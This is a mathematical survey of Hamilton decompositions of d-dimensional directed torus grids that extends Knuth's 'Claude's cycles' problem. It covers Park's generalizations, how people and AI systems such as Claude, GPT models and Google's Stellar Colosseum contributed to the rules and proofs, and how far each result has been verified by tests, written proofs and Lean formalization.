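When all sides have the same length m ≥ 3, removing the d arcs that lead to any chosen vertex of D_d(m) turns the cycles of a Hamilton decomposition into d arc-disjoint Hamiltonian paths that start at that vertex. A further path is impossible, because d + 1 paths would need (d + 1)(m^d − 1) arcs and the grid has only d·m^d. The decomposition also shows that at least one Hamiltonian cycle remains after any fewer than d arcs are removed, since each removed arc breaks at most one cycle.

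### Products of other digraphs

Park's equal-side theorem also applies to digraphs that are not grids. In the product of several digraphs, a vertex consists of one vertex from each, and an arc moves one of these along an arc of its digraph. If each of d digraphs has n vertices, with n at least 3, and splits into r Hamiltonian cycles, then their product splits into dr Hamiltonian cycles.

For example, take the residues modulo 5 as vertices, with arcs that add 1 and arcs that add 2. The arcs of each kind form a Hamiltonian cycle. The product of two copies has 25 vertices and 100 arcs. Half of the arcs add 1 to one of the coordinates and form the square grid D_2(5). The other half add 2 to one of the coordinates, and they also form D_2(5) if we renumber the residues in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. Each half splits into two Hamiltonian cycles, so the product splits into four.

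The general proof works the same way. We number the r cycles of each digraph and combine the first cycles of all the digraphs, then the second cycles, and so on. Each combination is a copy of D_d(n). The digraphs must have the same number of cycles, or some cycles would have no partners. They must also have the same number of vertices, because cycles of lengths 3 and 4 would produce the 3 × 4 grid, which can't be split into Hamiltonian cycles.

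The product theorem also settles some grids with unequal sides. The 4 × 6 grid has 24 vertices and splits into two cycles, so the 4 × 6 × 4 × 6 grid splits into four cycles of 576 vertices. The 2 × 8 and 4 × 4 grids each have 16 vertices and split into two cycles, so the 2 × 8 × 4 × 4 grid splits into four cycles of 256 vertices. Applying the theorem to two or more copies of D_2(2), which has four vertices and splits into two cycles, gives another proof that the cubes of even dimension at least 4 split.

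### Stretched grids

In a second application, Park changes the number of layers. We can describe a vertex of D_d(m) by its layer number and d − 1 of its coordinates. Every arc then raises the layer number and one of these coordinates, or only the layer number if the arc raises the omitted coordinate.

Park keeps these arcs but takes the layer number modulo am, for any whole number a, and the other coordinates modulo m as before. The rule for the first m layers is unchanged. In the remaining layers, each colour repeats one kind of step, different from those of the other colours. The extra layers come in blocks of m, and over each block the step raises its coordinate by m, which is 0 modulo m. The return maps therefore stay the same, and each colour is still a single cycle.

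With d = 2, m = 3 and a = 2, the vertices are pairs (h, x), where the layer number h is taken modulo 6 and x modulo 3. One colour raises x by 1 in layer 0 and leaves it unchanged in the other five layers. The other colour does the reverse. Every six steps, each colour returns to the layer where it started, with x raised by 1 for the first colour and by 5, or 2 modulo 3, for the second. Each colour therefore takes three rounds of six steps to get back to its starting vertex, visiting all 18 vertices.

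The 3 × 6 grid has as many vertices as the stretched grid and also has two arcs from each, but it has no decomposition. Every arc in the stretched grid moves to the next layer, so every closed route has at least six arcs, whereas in the 3 × 6 grid three arcs that raise x form a closed route. Stretching thus produces new decomposable digraphs, but not the ordinary grids with unequal sides.

### Steps that divide into bases

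We can also keep the vertices of the equal-sided grid, which are the d-tuples of residues modulo m, and change the steps. Each step s is also a d-tuple, and it gives an arc from every vertex v to v + s. The resulting digraph is called a Cayley digraph. In 1997 Meng and Huang gave sufficient conditions for Hamilton decompositions of Cayley digraphs of finite abelian groups, and these conditions are also necessary when there are exactly two steps.

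Park's result covers lists of steps that divide into bases. A basis is a set of d steps such that every d-tuple is a combination of them in exactly one way, with coefficients modulo m. In two dimensions, the steps (a, b) and (c, e) form a basis exactly when the determinant ae − bc is a unit modulo m. If we use the coefficients as coordinates, each step in a basis raises a different coordinate by 1, so the arcs from that basis form a copy of D_d(m). A list that divides into k bases therefore gives kd Hamiltonian cycles for every m ≥ 3 and d ≥ 2.

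Take m = 4 and the steps (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2). The first two form a basis, and so do the last two, whose determinant is 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1. For the second pair, the rule for the square grid takes the step (1, 1) once and then (1, 2) three times, over and over:

00, 11, 23, 31, 03, 10, 22, 30, 02, 13, 21, 33, 01, 12, 20, 32, and back to 00.

This cycle visits all 16 vertices. The other cycle from this pair takes (1, 2) once and (1, 1) three times, and the first pair gives two more cycles. Together, the four cycles use all 64 arcs.

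The result also covers grids in which every coordinate can go down as well as up. The steps that raise one coordinate by 1 form one basis, and those that lower one coordinate by 1 form another, so the grid splits into 2d Hamiltonian cycles.

When m is a power of a prime r, a theorem by Edmonds implies that a list of kd steps divides into k bases exactly when no subspace of dimension w contains more than kw of the steps reduced modulo r. A subspace here is a set of d-tuples of residues modulo r that is closed under addition and under multiplication by residues. For four steps in two dimensions, the condition is that no step is zero modulo r and at most two are multiples of the same step modulo r.

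If m has several prime factors, the list may pass this test for each prime and still not divide into bases modulo m. Park's example has m = 30 and four steps in two dimensions:

| Step | Modulo 2 | Modulo 3 | Modulo 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| s₂ = (15, 16) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| s₃ = (10, 21) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| s₄ = (6, 25) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

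For each prime, two of the steps reduce to (1, 0) and the other two to (0, 1), so the list divides easily into two bases. But the divisions conflict. There are only three ways to put four steps into two pairs, and each fails for one of the primes:

| Pairs | Determinants | Common factor with 30 |
|---|---|---|
| s₁, s₂ and s₃, s₄ | 16 and 124 | 2 |
| s₁, s₃ and s₂, s₄ | 21 and 279 | 3 |
| s₁, s₄ and s₂, s₃ | 25 and 155 | 5 |

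We cannot avoid this by solving the problem for each prime and combining the answers. A residue modulo 30 corresponds to residues modulo 2, 3 and 5, but one step changes all three at once, so the separate solutions would have to choose the same step at every vertex.

The digraph's steps reach all 900 vertices, because s₁ is (1, 0) and 4s₂ − 3s₃ is (30, 1), which is (0, 1) modulo 30. Dividing the steps into bases cannot produce a decomposition here, but four Hamiltonian cycles might still exist, with colours that mix the steps in some other way.

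Park leaves the general problem open. One question is which sets of steps allow a construction that still works after repeated coordinate splitting, as the one for equal-sided grids does. Another question is which explicit families of digraphs go beyond the stretched grids and the step sets that divide into bases.

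## How people and AI systems found the extensions

Efforts to extend Claude's rule ranged from a single prompt to a system that writes and criticises dozens of drafts for one difficult step of a proof. People chose the problem in every case, and often they also supplied the rule that needed a proof, suggested a better tool or ended a session that had gone wrong. Most of what we know about these efforts comes from people whose attempts succeeded.

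### Claude's session on odd m

Stappers gave Claude the problem and one standing instruction, which was to record the result of every test program run in a file named plan.md before doing anything else. Claude went through 31 numbered explorations, which Knuth summarizes in his note.

Several early ideas failed. Claude first required colours 0, 1 and 2 to raise i, j and k in cyclic order at every vertex, so that it only had to choose the starting coordinate. None of the linear or simple quadratic formulas it tried for this choice worked. The rule it eventually found also uses the order k, j, i, which this restriction excludes. A brute-force search through the colourings for m = 3 was then too slow. In exploration 4, Claude wrote down one Hamiltonian cycle for general m and removed its arcs from the grid, but it could not split the remaining arcs into two more cycles.

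Search became more useful after exploration 15, when Claude divided the grid into layers. A backtracking program, which extends a partial colouring and undoes its last choice at every dead end, solved m = 3 in a tenth of a second. Claude also used simulated annealing, which makes random changes and gradually stops accepting those that worsen the result. Larger annealing runs produced no pattern, and after exploration 25 Claude concluded: "SA can find solutions but cannot give a general construction. Need pure math."

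Claude next tried to get three cycles by rotating one of them, but this failed. In exploration 30, it went back to a solution that annealing had found ten explorations earlier and noticed that the assignment in each layer depended on a single coordinate, j in layer 0 and i in layers 1 and 2. In exploration 31, it took the decisive step of generalizing this pattern into the program for odd m.

Stappers had to restart the session when Claude stopped on random errors, which lost some of the earlier search results, and he had to remind Claude after every two or three programs to update the file. The file may have mattered a good deal, since the solution came from a result from ten explorations earlier. But Knuth reports no session without the file, so we cannot tell whether Claude would have found the rule anyway.

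### Claude's two attempts at even m

Once the odd case was done, Stappers asked Claude to continue with even m. It got stuck, and after a while it was, in his words, "not even able to write and run explore programs correctly anymore". He found this "very weird" and stopped the search.

It is unclear why Claude could no longer run its own programs. The problem's greater difficulty alone does not explain it, but the length of the session may have contributed. Stappers tried again on 2 March in a session of about four hours and reported no such breakdown.

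In the second attempt, Claude wrote a program that set up part of a layer rule similar to the one for odd m, then searched for changes that would complete it. If two-colour exchanges could turn the obvious colouring into this starting point, then the starting point had the wrong sign for even m, and no further exchanges could have completed it.

Claude relied on annealing and backtracking until Stappers suggested CP-SAT, a constraint solver in Google's OR-Tools toolkit. A constraint solver searches for values that satisfy a given set of conditions. CP-SAT has a built-in condition that requires the selected arcs to form a single closed route, as the arcs of each colour must. The program could now find a solution within seconds.

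This made the search much faster but did not bring Claude closer to a general rule. Stappers noted that Claude spent the last part of the session mostly on speeding up the search instead of looking for a construction. In the odd case it had found a pattern from a single solution, but here it found no pattern even though it could generate solutions quickly. The two attempts show that Claude Opus 4.6 could fail at this step even with several hours and a good solver, but not that it would always fail, because two sessions are too few and the second ended without a definite obstacle.

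### Ho's prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro

Ho used GPT-5.3-Codex for the program and GPT-5.4 Pro, which had just come out, for the proof. Knuth prints the prompt for the proof but not the one for the program.

The prompt gave GPT-5.4 Pro the program and a link to Knuth's note. It asked for a rigorous proof that the program always yields three cycles of length m³ when m is even and at least 8. It also asked why the method works and whether there are simpler constructions. GPT-5.4 Pro produced the 14-page proof described earlier. Ho told Knuth that the paper was entirely the machine's doing and that he had not had to edit it at all. The record of the interaction is public.

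Ho's statement concerns the writing of the proof, and is strong evidence that a model turned a short request into a complete argument about infinitely many grids. But the request gave GPT-5.4 Pro a precise statement to prove, and Ho's tests of the program had already shown that it was very probably true. The linked note also explained how to follow a colour through the vertices of one layer, which is how the proof begins, so the model's use of this idea is not evidence that it could have discovered it.

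We know less about the discovery of the rule itself. Ho described the program as "generated by" GPT-5.3-Codex, but Knuth's note does not record how many attempts this took, how long they lasted or what Ho told the model.

### Two models working together

Reitbauer told Knuth on 6 March that he had found the proof of his rule for odd m by pasting selected text back and forth between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both set to reason at length before answering. It is unclear from his remark how much the models contributed to the rule itself.

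Aquino-Michaels also used GPT and Claude as two agents that shared data. An agent here is a language model that can carry out a series of steps, such as writing a program, running it and using the result. Aquino-Michaels calls the method "multi-agent structured exploration" in the subtitle of *Completing Claude's cycles*. Besides his rules for odd and even m, he found the paper by Darijani and colleagues, which Knuth had missed.

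Knuth considers the two models' skills complementary. He particularly praises the paper's analysis of how they worked together, which he thinks could matter for how people approach new problems. He does not say which model contributed which part of the rules.

These two successes cannot show that two models were better than one, because Knuth mentions no runs in which GPT or Claude worked on the same task alone. Reitbauer and Aquino-Michaels also directed the exchange themselves, so their choices contributed to the results. A second model could plausibly help, since it can check a proof without having followed the reasoning that produced it and may try a different approach when the first is stuck.

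### Park's programme

Park's work lasted much longer than any of these sessions. It began with three dimensions in March and reached all dimensions and all m from 3 upwards in September. Park names the AI systems in disclosures at the end of the papers:

| Work | AI systems | Tasks listed for each system |
|---|---|---|
| Odd m, five dimensions | GPT-5.5 Pro | Exploring proofs, including the design of the table of zeros and the case analysis of the trips |
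| Odd m, five dimensions | GPT-5.5 Codex | Drafting the Lean code |
| Odd m, five dimensions | Claude Opus 4.7 | Improving the explanation and the writing |
| Odd m, all dimensions | GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Codex | No list by system |
| Even m, all dimensions | GPT-6-Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT 6 Astra | No list by system |

The table of zeros and the case analysis are the hardest parts of the five-dimensional proof. Park credits GPT-5.5 Pro with contributing to both, and reports personally verifying all the mathematics and Lean theorems.

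In the September paper on equal-side tori, Park writes that AI "contributed extensively" to the proofs, finite calculations, Lean code and text. AI systems also compared research notes and helped develop the supporting arguments that choose the colours for each coordinate split and those that follow a colour back to its starting layer. Park reports choosing the research direction and proof strategy and reviewing the mathematics, and takes sole responsibility for the results. Park also thanks Joonkyung Lee for guidance.

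These disclosures are unusually specific, but they do not identify where individual ideas came from, such as carrying one extra cycle through all the splits and removing it at the end. For the division of work, Park refers to the earlier version of the paper and a contribution record published with the Lean code.

We cannot separate the newer models' contribution to the harder even case from that of Park's new method, so the table does not measure progress in AI alone. The even case was solved after newer models became available, but those models also started from a method that was missing in April. That month, Park wrote that even m would need a different table or some other way of joining cycles, and the code repository already contained programs that explored even side lengths. Coordinate splitting followed in June, and the September proof depends on it.

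### Stellar Colosseum

One model produced Ho's proof in response to a single request. Stellar Colosseum, the Google system that drafted proofs for Aquino-Michaels's rule and for the newer short rule, organizes many model calls into stages. Lin and colleagues built it for proofs that are too long for a single response and in which an early mistake can invalidate everything after it. For Knuth's problem, people had already chosen the two rules, and the system had to prove that each works for arbitrary even m.

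The process has four main stages:

1. **Exploration.** Several explorers each propose a strategy, with one main route, at most two alternatives and the first serious obstacle. They do not write a proof yet. A separate check then decides whether one of the strategies is definite enough to develop, even if a difficult lemma is still unproved.
2. **Division.** The system splits the chosen strategy into smaller problems, one for each section of the proof, and records which sections depend on which others.
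3. **Solution.** It solves independent sections in parallel. A reviewer checks each section before later ones may use it, and a section that fails goes back for another attempt without affecting the rest.
4. **Global check.** Reviewers read the assembled proof as a whole and look for missing cases, changed definitions and results applied under the wrong assumptions. If they reject it, the system revises the faulty sections or, when the strategy itself has failed, returns to exploration.

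Along the way, critics, which Lin and colleagues call "falsers", must check proposed strategies for hidden assumptions, boundary cases and counterexamples. They may not rewrite or defend the strategy they are checking. Under their instructions, a program crash counts only as missing evidence, not as a mathematical counterexample.

The system then combines proposals along with their criticisms. Each stage after exploration normally starts with 16 candidates. The system writes eight new versions, each drawing on five randomly chosen candidates, then five more, each drawing on five of those eight, and finally combines the five into one. It carries serious objections forward until a later version resolves them. In the global check, one concrete fatal error is enough to reject a proof, however many reviewers approve it.

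The global check is useful for the rules for even m because a proof of them can fail as a whole even when each section looks correct. Lin and colleagues present the two drafts as evidence that the system can sustain an argument far longer than a typical model response, which is a different achievement from finding a rule.

Google (2026) described the work more broadly in an announcement on 31 August. It lists "Knuth's Cycles Conjecture" among seven open problems solved with Gemini 3.7 Flash and Teamwork, Google's framework for groups of AI agents, and describes the proofs as verified in Lean. Lin and colleagues mention only proof drafts and name Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model they used for open-ended research. The even case had already been settled in March.

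### A reinforcement-learning exercise

A teaching website about Knuth's note uses the problem to introduce reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The program moves through the grid by choosing which coordinate to raise at each vertex. It gets 1 point for each new vertex and 100 points for a complete Hamiltonian cycle. If it returns to a vertex too early, it loses 10 points and the attempt ends.

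According to the website, a program trained only on the 27-vertex grid succeeded on every attempt on the 6,859-vertex grid (m = 19). The website describes this as a sign that the choice at each vertex follows a pattern that does not depend on the grid's size. That is plausible, because most Hamiltonian cycles of the small grid do not extend to all odd m under Knuth's enlargement.

But the reward is for a single Hamiltonian cycle, whereas Knuth asked for three that share no arc. Claude had a single cycle for general m by exploration 4 and took 27 more explorations to find a decomposition. The website leaves finding a second, disjoint cycle as an exercise. Even a second cycle would not be enough, because the remaining arcs might split the vertices among several shorter cycles instead of forming one cycle through all of them.

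The website's account also hides Claude's failure to solve the even case. It says that Knuth challenged Claude with a question about odd m. According to Knuth, Stappers posed the question, which also covered even m.

### Failed attempts and controlled comparisons

Knuth's note is the main source for the work of early March, but the attempts it describes are not a representative sample. Stappers and Ho are friends of his, and Reitbauer and Aquino-Michaels wrote to him because they had results. Someone whose model found nothing had little reason to write. The note describes Claude's failures with even m, but only as a follow-up to its success with odd m. On 6 March, Knuth asked readers to stop sending him their thoughts on the problem. Nobody knows how many people tried it with an AI system, so we cannot work out a success rate.

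These cases also don't let us compare the models fairly. Claude Opus 4.6 spent four hours on even m on 2 March without finding a general rule, and two days later Ho had one from GPT-5.3-Codex. But we do not know how long Codex worked, how many times Ho tried, or whether he gave it the rule for odd m as a starting point. Any of these could explain the difference.

For more controlled evidence we have to look at other problems. Lin and colleagues tested Stellar Colosseum on TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from research papers in theoretical computer science. An automated grader compared each proof with a known one:

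| Method | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Stellar Colosseum | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in Stellar Colosseum | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Pro alone | 68.0% |
| Selection between the two Stellar Colosseum proofs | 71.0% |

The first two rows use the same model, so the system helped. But it also makes many more model calls, and some of the gain may come from the additional computation alone. Separating the two effects would require running Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same amount of computation but without the stages and critics. GPT-5.6 Pro, a stronger model, did nearly as well without the system.

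The last row is relevant to the idea behind Reitbauer's and Aquino-Michaels's work. For each theorem, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote eight reviews of Gemini 3.1 Pro's proof. Lin and colleagues submitted that proof if at least five reviews were favourable, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's own proof otherwise. This method solved 48 more problems than the better of the two runs, so the models must often have failed on different theorems. GPT and Claude may complement each other in the same way, but this experiment did not include them.

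Lin and colleagues also measured how much it helps to run programs, as Claude did throughout its work on Knuth's problem. The system solved 213 of 222 programming problems when it could not run its own code and 218 when it could. The benefit may be greater when searching for Hamiltonian cycles, because a program can find an error in a proposed rule within seconds by counting steps.

Repeating the original experiment is now also harder because the rules and proofs have been public since March, so a model could look them up or have been trained on them. Lin and colleagues partly addressed this problem in a separate test on Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model had already disproved. They cut off internet access, and after 15 rounds of exploration their system arrived at the same central approach as the published solution. This rules out a web search during the run, but not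 knowledge from training. A clean repetition of Claude's session would need a model trained before March 2026, no internet access, and many independent runs with the failures counted.

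## How far each result has been verified

The results on Knuth's problem rest on computer tests of a rule for particular side lengths, proofs written for human readers, and proofs that Lean has checked step by step. A test does not cover grids larger than those tested, a reader can overlook a gap in a proof, and a correct Lean proof can prove a slightly different theorem from the one intended.

### Tests on particular grids

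A test proves the result for a single grid if a correct program follows each colour and finds three Hamiltonian cycles that share no arc. Park's table for m = 4 needs only this test. Stappers's run of Claude's program settled the 50 grids with odd m from 3 to 101 this way, and Ho's run settled the 97 grids with even m from 8 to 200.

Sixteen of the cycles that Knuth enlarged from the 27-vertex grid work at m = 5 but fail at m = 7. According to Knuth, the cycles that pass both tests work for every odd m. The tests alone could not have shown this, because a cycle could pass both and still fail at a larger value, such as m = 9.

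Other rules fail only for certain remainders. For example, the first version of Park's Route E fails when m leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6. Testing only multiples of 6, however many, would never reveal that failure. Ho's tests were stronger evidence because they covered every even side length in a long range.

A failed test is conclusive, so the failures at m = 5 and m = 7 prove that at most 760 of the rules from Knuth's method work for all odd m. Whether all 760 work depends on his statement about the remaining cycles, which he proves only for Claude's three cycles.

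### Claude's rule

A written proof covers every m at once, but it usually leaves some steps to the reader. Knuth proves in full that colour 0 of Claude's rule is a Hamiltonian cycle. For the other two colours, he lists the order in which the vertices of layer 0 appear, and the reader has to confirm that each one leads to the next. The misprinted range of layers in early copies did not affect the theorem, but a reader could easily have missed a more serious error of the same kind.

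Kim Morrison, a member of the Lean community, removed this uncertainty by formalizing Knuth's proof. Morrison posted the Lean version by 4 March, four days after the date on Knuth's note. Knuth heard about it from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard and was glad, since he had "been getting more errorprone lately".

AI Beat (2026) reports that Mikito Iwamasa produced a second formalization in mid-March. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the theorems and lemmas, other agents repaired the steps that did not compile, and the Axiom Lean Engine verified the result. Lean had already checked the individual steps, so the second formalization adds little to our confidence in them. But if Iwamasa wrote the formal statement independently, a mistake in the statement is less likely.

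Claude's rule thus has all three kinds of evidence.

### The AI-written proofs for even m

Knuth called GPT-5.4 Pro's 14-page proof of Ho's rule "apparently flawless", and Lin and colleagues describe it as complete. Neither reports a line-by-line check or a Lean version.

*A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* leaves two kinds of checking to the reader. The first is translating the program's long table into movements within layer 0. For colour 1, the proof works through part of one unusual row and describes the others as similar. For colour 0, it does the same with the middle rows and calls the rest "similar finite checks". These steps are mechanical, and a short program could compare each row with the description in the proof.

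The second task is to follow the order of the three trips that colours 0 and 2 make through the rows. Each ordinary row rotates this order, so only the number of such rows modulo 3 matters. The special rows depend only on whether m/2 is even or odd. If this description of the rows is proved, only six cases remain to be checked, one for each remainder of m/2 on division by 6. The side lengths 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 include all six, so checking them settles the infinitely many grids that the description covers.

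Ho's tests, which covered these six side lengths, make it very likely that the rule is correct. They did not check the proof, which could contain a false step even if the rule is correct.

Lin and colleagues call the 46-page and 75-page proofs from Stellar Colosseum drafts. Computer checks support Aquino-Michaels's rule, the subject of the shorter draft, but they don't verify the proof. Lin and colleagues warn that a review by the system's own models that finds no defect "does not establish correctness", and they report no check of either draft by a mathematician or in Lean.

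Their experiment on TCS-Bench indicates how reliable such reviews are. It used reviews to choose which of two proofs to submit for each theorem. Perfect choices would have given a success rate of 77.3%. Gemini 3.7 Flash's reviews gave 71.0%, and the verifier built into the Gemini 3.1 Pro run gave 64.7%. Model reviews are therefore useful evidence, but they still accept some wrong proofs and reject some correct ones.

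Google's announcement of proofs verified in Lean names a different model, so it may refer to other proofs. If Lean has checked a proof for one of the two rules, the proof's formal statement will show which rule it covers and the smallest side length it covers.

None of this casts doubt on whether decompositions exist for even m, because Park's Lean proof does not use any of these three rules.

### Park's theorem in Lean

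Park's Lean code is in a repository called Torus Hamilton Decomposition Program, which Park cites under the name aria1th. Release 0.3.0-alleven, dated 11 September 2026, contains two final theorems. `TorusEven.even_modulus_tori_all_dimensions` covers every even m ≥ 4 and every d ≥ 2. `TorusAll.all_moduli_tori_all_dimensions` adds odd m, so it covers every m ≥ 3.

In the formal version, a vertex is a function that assigns a residue modulo m to each of the d coordinates. A decomposition colours every arc so that, for each colour, the map from a vertex to the next one is a single cycle. This is the definition we have used throughout. The theorem is only that a decomposition exists, whereas Morrison's formalization is about the particular rule that Claude found.

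Because any decomposition is enough to prove existence, the Lean proof does not have to use the same ones as the September paper. It differs in three cases:

| Case | Construction in the paper | Construction in the final Lean theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Three dimensions, even m | The correction built around three lines in layer 1 | Route E |
| Five dimensions, m = 4 | A special starting pattern for four layers | Another explicit decomposition, also called Route E |
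| All dimensions, odd m | Repeated coordinate splitting with totals of ±1 and ±2 | Park's earlier, longer proof |

Park designed the paper's new three-dimensional correction for reuse when d is odd and at least 7. The existence theorem for d = 3 does not need this correction, and Park had already formalized a three-dimensional construction in March. Lean has also checked the central calculation for the new correction, which shows that the correction's return map is a single cycle.

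The final Lean theorem does not include the paper's own decomposition of D_5(4), but a Python script supplied with the paper checks it completely by following each colour through all 1,024 vertices. The script also tests the paper's five-dimensional construction for every even m up to 14, where the grid has 537,824 vertices, and the return tables for the three-dimensional correction up to m = 120. These tests can catch misprints in the paper that Lean cannot, because Lean checks only the code.

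Some of the paper's other results have only written proofs, including the shorter selection argument for odd m and the exact description of when suitable selections exist for even m. Park's list of the main formalized results also omits the theorem on products of other digraphs and the theorem on steps that divide into bases. Both follow from the main theorem by the short arguments given earlier, so a reader has little left to check.

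### The 106 additional axioms

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends. Lean's reference manual describes three of them as standard and benign:

- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` selects an object from any collection known to be nonempty.
- `Quot.sound` makes equivalent objects equal once we have grouped them into classes.

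Park's theorem for all m depends on these three axioms and on 106 more, which come from a command called `native_decide`. According to Lean's technical documentation, Lean compiles a yes-or-no question into a program, runs it and, if the answer is yes, adds that answer as an axiom. The kernel, the small part of Lean that checks proofs, does not repeat the computation.

The number 106 is less alarming than it looks, because the list in Park's release includes a separate axiom for each computed result. Lean used to justify all such computations by one general axiom, so an older version might have shown a single extra axiom for the same work. Breitner (2026) announced the change in a February message, *Heads up*.

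To accept these axioms, we have to trust Lean's compiler and the rest of the software that runs the compiled programs, as well as the kernel. If a fault in any of them turned a "no" into a "yes", Lean would add a false axiom, and it could then prove anything. The dependence varies a great deal from one part of the theorem to another:

| Result | Additional axioms | Source of the additional axioms |
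|---|---|---|
| Even d, even m ≥ 4 | 0 | None |
| Odd d ≥ 7, even m ≥ 4 | 0 | None |
| d = 5, even m ≥ 6 | 0 | None |
| All d ≥ 2, even m ≥ 4 | 18 | 14 checks of Route E in three dimensions, for m = 6 and m = 8, and 4 checks of D_5(4) |
| All d ≥ 2, all m ≥ 3 | 106 | The same 18, and 88 from the earlier proof for odd m |

For even m, the hardest parts of the theorem need no compiled computation. The 18 additional axioms concern grids with 216, 512 and 1,024 vertices, and anyone can check these cases with a separate program. Park's proof for the new three-dimensional correction also uses only the standard axioms. If it replaced Route E in the final theorem, the 14 axioms for m = 6 and m = 8 should no longer be needed, leaving four.

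For odd m, readers can also avoid trusting the compiler by checking the newer proof, which uses coordinate splitting. It is a few pages long, can be checked by hand and needs no computer search. The 88 axioms belong to the earlier proof, and a Lean version of the newer one would probably make them unnecessary.

### How to judge a new result

Four checks cover most of what can go wrong with a new claim about these decompositions:

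1. Find the exact range of m and d. "The even case" may mean m ≥ 8, as in GPT-5.4 Pro's proof, or m ≥ 6, as in Route E, and the smaller grids then need solutions of their own. A construction for every even m in three dimensions does not cover five.
2. Try the small and exceptional cases. Run the rule on the smallest grids in its range and on at least one grid for each remainder that it treats separately. Then see where the proof uses m > 2. An argument that would work just as well for D_3(2) must be wrong, because that grid has no Hamilton decomposition.
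3. Read the formal statement, including its definitions. Google DeepMind's formal version of Knuth's problem is a useful comparison. It asks for three permutations, each a single cycle that moves every vertex along an arc, and it requires every arc to belong to exactly one of them. Without this last requirement, we could take the same Hamiltonian cycle three times, and the statement would follow from Curran and Witte's theorem of 1985. DeepMind also states the cases of odd m, m = 2 and even m > 2 separately, so a proof that starts at m = 8 would not match the third.
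4. List the axioms with `#print axioms`. If only the three standard ones appear, the proof does not depend on compiled computations. Names containing `_native` mean that it does, and it is worth finding out which grids they concern and repeating those computations with other software. The name `sorryAx` means that the proof is incomplete. Any other axiom is an assumption that someone added, and the theorem holds only if that assumption is sound.
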